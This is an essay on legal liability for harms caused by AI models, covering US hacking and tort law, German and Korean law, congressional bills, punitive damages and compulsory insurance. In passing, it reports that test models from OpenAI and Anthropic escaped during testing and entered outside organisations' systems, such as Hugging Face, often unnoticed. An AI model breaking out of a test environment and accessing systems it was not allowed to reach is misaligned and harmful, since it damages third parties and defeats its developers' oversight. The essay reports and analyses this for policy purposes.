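The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes hacking a crime and lets victims sue over violations. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that running a powerful hacking model with its safeguards off and an outside connection could meet the recklessness standard in one of the Act's provisions. But that standard applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have meant its models to enter anyone's systems.

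The three lawyers cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university and military computers. The case is of limited use as a precedent for AI harms because Morris intended his program to enter computers he had no right to use. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also bars civil suits under the Act for negligent software design, and any AI company would surely cite that provision in its defense.

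Negligence is the more likely basis for a civil suit. The claimant would have to show that the lab failed to guard against a foreseeable harm, and Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that this becomes easier as incidents accumulate. A lab whose test model escapes in 2027 would struggle to argue that the escape was unforeseeable. However, American courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, and a hacked company's main costs are investigators and staff time.

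A German company could argue that the intrusion infringed its right to run an established business, which the courts protect under section 823 of the Civil Code, but it would have to prove fault. Korea's Article 750 is broader because it doesn't list the interests it protects, so a Korean company with purely financial losses may have the simplest claim. It would still have to prove that the test was careless.

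Public authorities will probably act before any court awards damages. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. In June, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases of hacking with AI. The European Commission is looking into the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, Jahangir says, and since 2 August it has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The hacked companies may prefer to settle privately, particularly those like Hugging Face, whose business depends on AI developers.

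### Disasters too large to pay for

A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or an agent might shut down a power grid. Thousands of bereaved families, injured people and businesses would sue, and governments might too. Their first claims would be for negligence and product liability.

In the United States, victims could also argue that developing such a model is an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting, which carries strict liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful. EU claimants could use the new Directive, which, unlike the old one, doesn't let member states cap total liability, as Germany did at €85 million. In Korea, victims would probably have to sue under Article 750 and prove negligence.

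Causation would be a serious obstacle to liability if a criminal had used the model, but the developer's limited assets are a larger obstacle. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and its developer has $100 billion in assets. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $100 million a year. A precaution that halved the risk would reduce expected harm by $500 million a year but reduce the developer's expected liability by only $50 million.

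The table gives rough estimates for the United States. Settlements do not count as judgments.

| Harm | Who will probably pay first | Odds of a damages judgment against an AI developer by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation fraud | Victims, then banks | 5% |
| Money lost by an agent | The agent's provider, in small refunds | 25% |
| Biased decisions | Employers, insurers and software vendors, in settlements | 20% |
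| Break-ins during tests | The developer, in settlements or penalties | 10% |
| A disaster | Victims and taxpayers | Under 1% |

The figure for disasters is so low partly because a suit of that size would take years to reach judgment.

### Bills on rogue agents

The break-ins led some senators to seek a change in the law. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley described AI agents as products and said that if a recklessly made one shut down a hospital or a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible" (Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026)). Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy proposed an AI Agent Accountability Act the same week.

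The US senators' bill would amend the hacking statute. The people who run an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage through hacking, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report on the proposal. Developers would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions. Both groups could face criminal charges and civil suits, and state attorneys general could bring cases.

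The "should have known" standard would remove the need to prove intent. OpenAI knew its models could hack because it was testing that ability, so the dispute would be about its precautions. But the standard is a low threshold for a crime. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, which would be harsh if the carelessness was an engineer misconfiguring a network. The civil half of the proposal is easier to defend.

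Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, told the same hearing that general consumer protection and tort law could already reach many of these cases. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm also proposed a private claim for victims of attacks by AI agents, and strict liability for attacks that cause death or serious physical injury. Ordinary law would still cover the cost of a hacked website.

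In the House, Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause (Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from early December with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*). That wording fits the break-ins almost exactly, because a hacked company is a third party and nobody intended the hack. It would probably not help the customer whose own agent lost her money, or the parents whom a scammer deliberately deceived.

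The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group on AI risk, wants to go further. Its model state law would impose strict liability on developers of the most advanced models, void contracts that require others to cover a developer's losses, forbid compulsory arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury.

### The case against wider liability

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against the companies that build general-purpose models, partly because those models produce benefits that developers cannot charge for. If a model helps a laboratory find a vaccine, the developer receives a subscription fee, but most of the value goes to the public. A developer that had to pay for every misuse would have reason to withhold the useful ability along with the dangerous one. Under negligence,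 a court can weigh the benefit before deciding whether the release was unreasonable.

The Yale professor's more troubling objection is that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models. For example, Anthropic's review created potential claims that would otherwise not have existed, because two of the first three organisations its models had entered had not noticed. Under strict liability, a company's lawyers would have more reason to advise against such reviews. A legal duty to report incidents, with penalties for concealment, would reduce this problem, but only if companies keep records.

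Others object on economic grounds. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that two earlier Hawley bills would set back American AI and the economy. At the September hearing, the Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China. The economic argument has some force against rules that make a developer pay for everything a customer does, but it is weak against a duty to keep a hacking test off the internet, which costs little and slows no useful product.

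Liability is harder to assign for open models because once a developer has published the weights, anyone can remove the safeguards and run the model on their own computers. A strict rule would make the developer responsible for software it can no longer change, while an exemption would let the victim sue only whoever ran the model, who may be unable to pay.

Ramakrishnan would instead adjust negligence law in two ways. Courts would award damages for financial and emotional losses when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. They would also let a jury decide the case without further evidence of carelessness when the behaviour resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong. Hugging Face could then sue without identifying which of OpenAI's decisions was faulty. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, similarly told Axios that when a self-driving car runs a red light, a court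 can infer fault without examining the car's software. Judges could adopt both changes without waiting for Congress.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a different approach, which offers developers immunity from liability in return for outside audits and public disclosure. This addresses the worry about secrecy, but victims would lose compensation, and the audits would have to be good enough to justify that loss.

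### Proposals for catastrophic risk

Law professor Gabriel Weil proposes using punitive damages to charge developers for disasters that would cost more than they could pay. In the trillion-dollar example, the company's assets leave $900 million of expected harm a year uncovered. If the same weakness in the model also caused ten small accidents a year, each costing $1 million, courts using Weil's approach would add $90 million to each award. The company would then face the full expected cost of the disaster before it happened, while it still had the money.

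That award would be 90 times the actual loss, far more than the Supreme Court usually allows. The Court might still uphold it, because it also considers the harm that misconduct could have caused. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld a punitive award of $10 million on actual damages of $19,000. But juries would have to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, and the estimates of opposing experts could differ by a factor of a thousand. Some disasters may also happen without smaller accidents first, so there would be no earlier suit in which to claim the extra money. German law has no punitive damages, and Korean law caps multiplied damages at three or five times the loss.

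Compulsory insurance would at least guarantee a fund for compensation. The closest American model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, under which each nuclear power site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator contributes, which brings the total to about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each lab a reason to monitor the others' safety. But the nuclear scheme also caps what operators owe, and $16 billion would cover only 1.6 per cent of a trillion-dollar loss. Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies, so the government might have to provide much of the cover itself.

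Testing or licensing before release does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. Three proposals in Congress would create a federal regulator with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let them also test models before internal use, which matters because the models that escaped in July were under test. Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, an earlier Senate draft paired a duty of care with an override of state AI laws. None of the three newer proposals would displace stronger state laws.

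The threshold for blocking a model will be a central dispute. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), would allow blocking only if a model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fall far below the draft's threshold.

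Ramakrishnan concludes that liability alone is inadequate for the most advanced models and that outside experts must check developers' work in advance. Regulators would still miss some problems, and a licence does not compensate victims, so they would also need a legal claim. Of the three, Hashim and colleagues describe only the SAFE AI Act as combining government testing with a broad liability rule. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. A company hacked by a model before then would have to rely on negligence.
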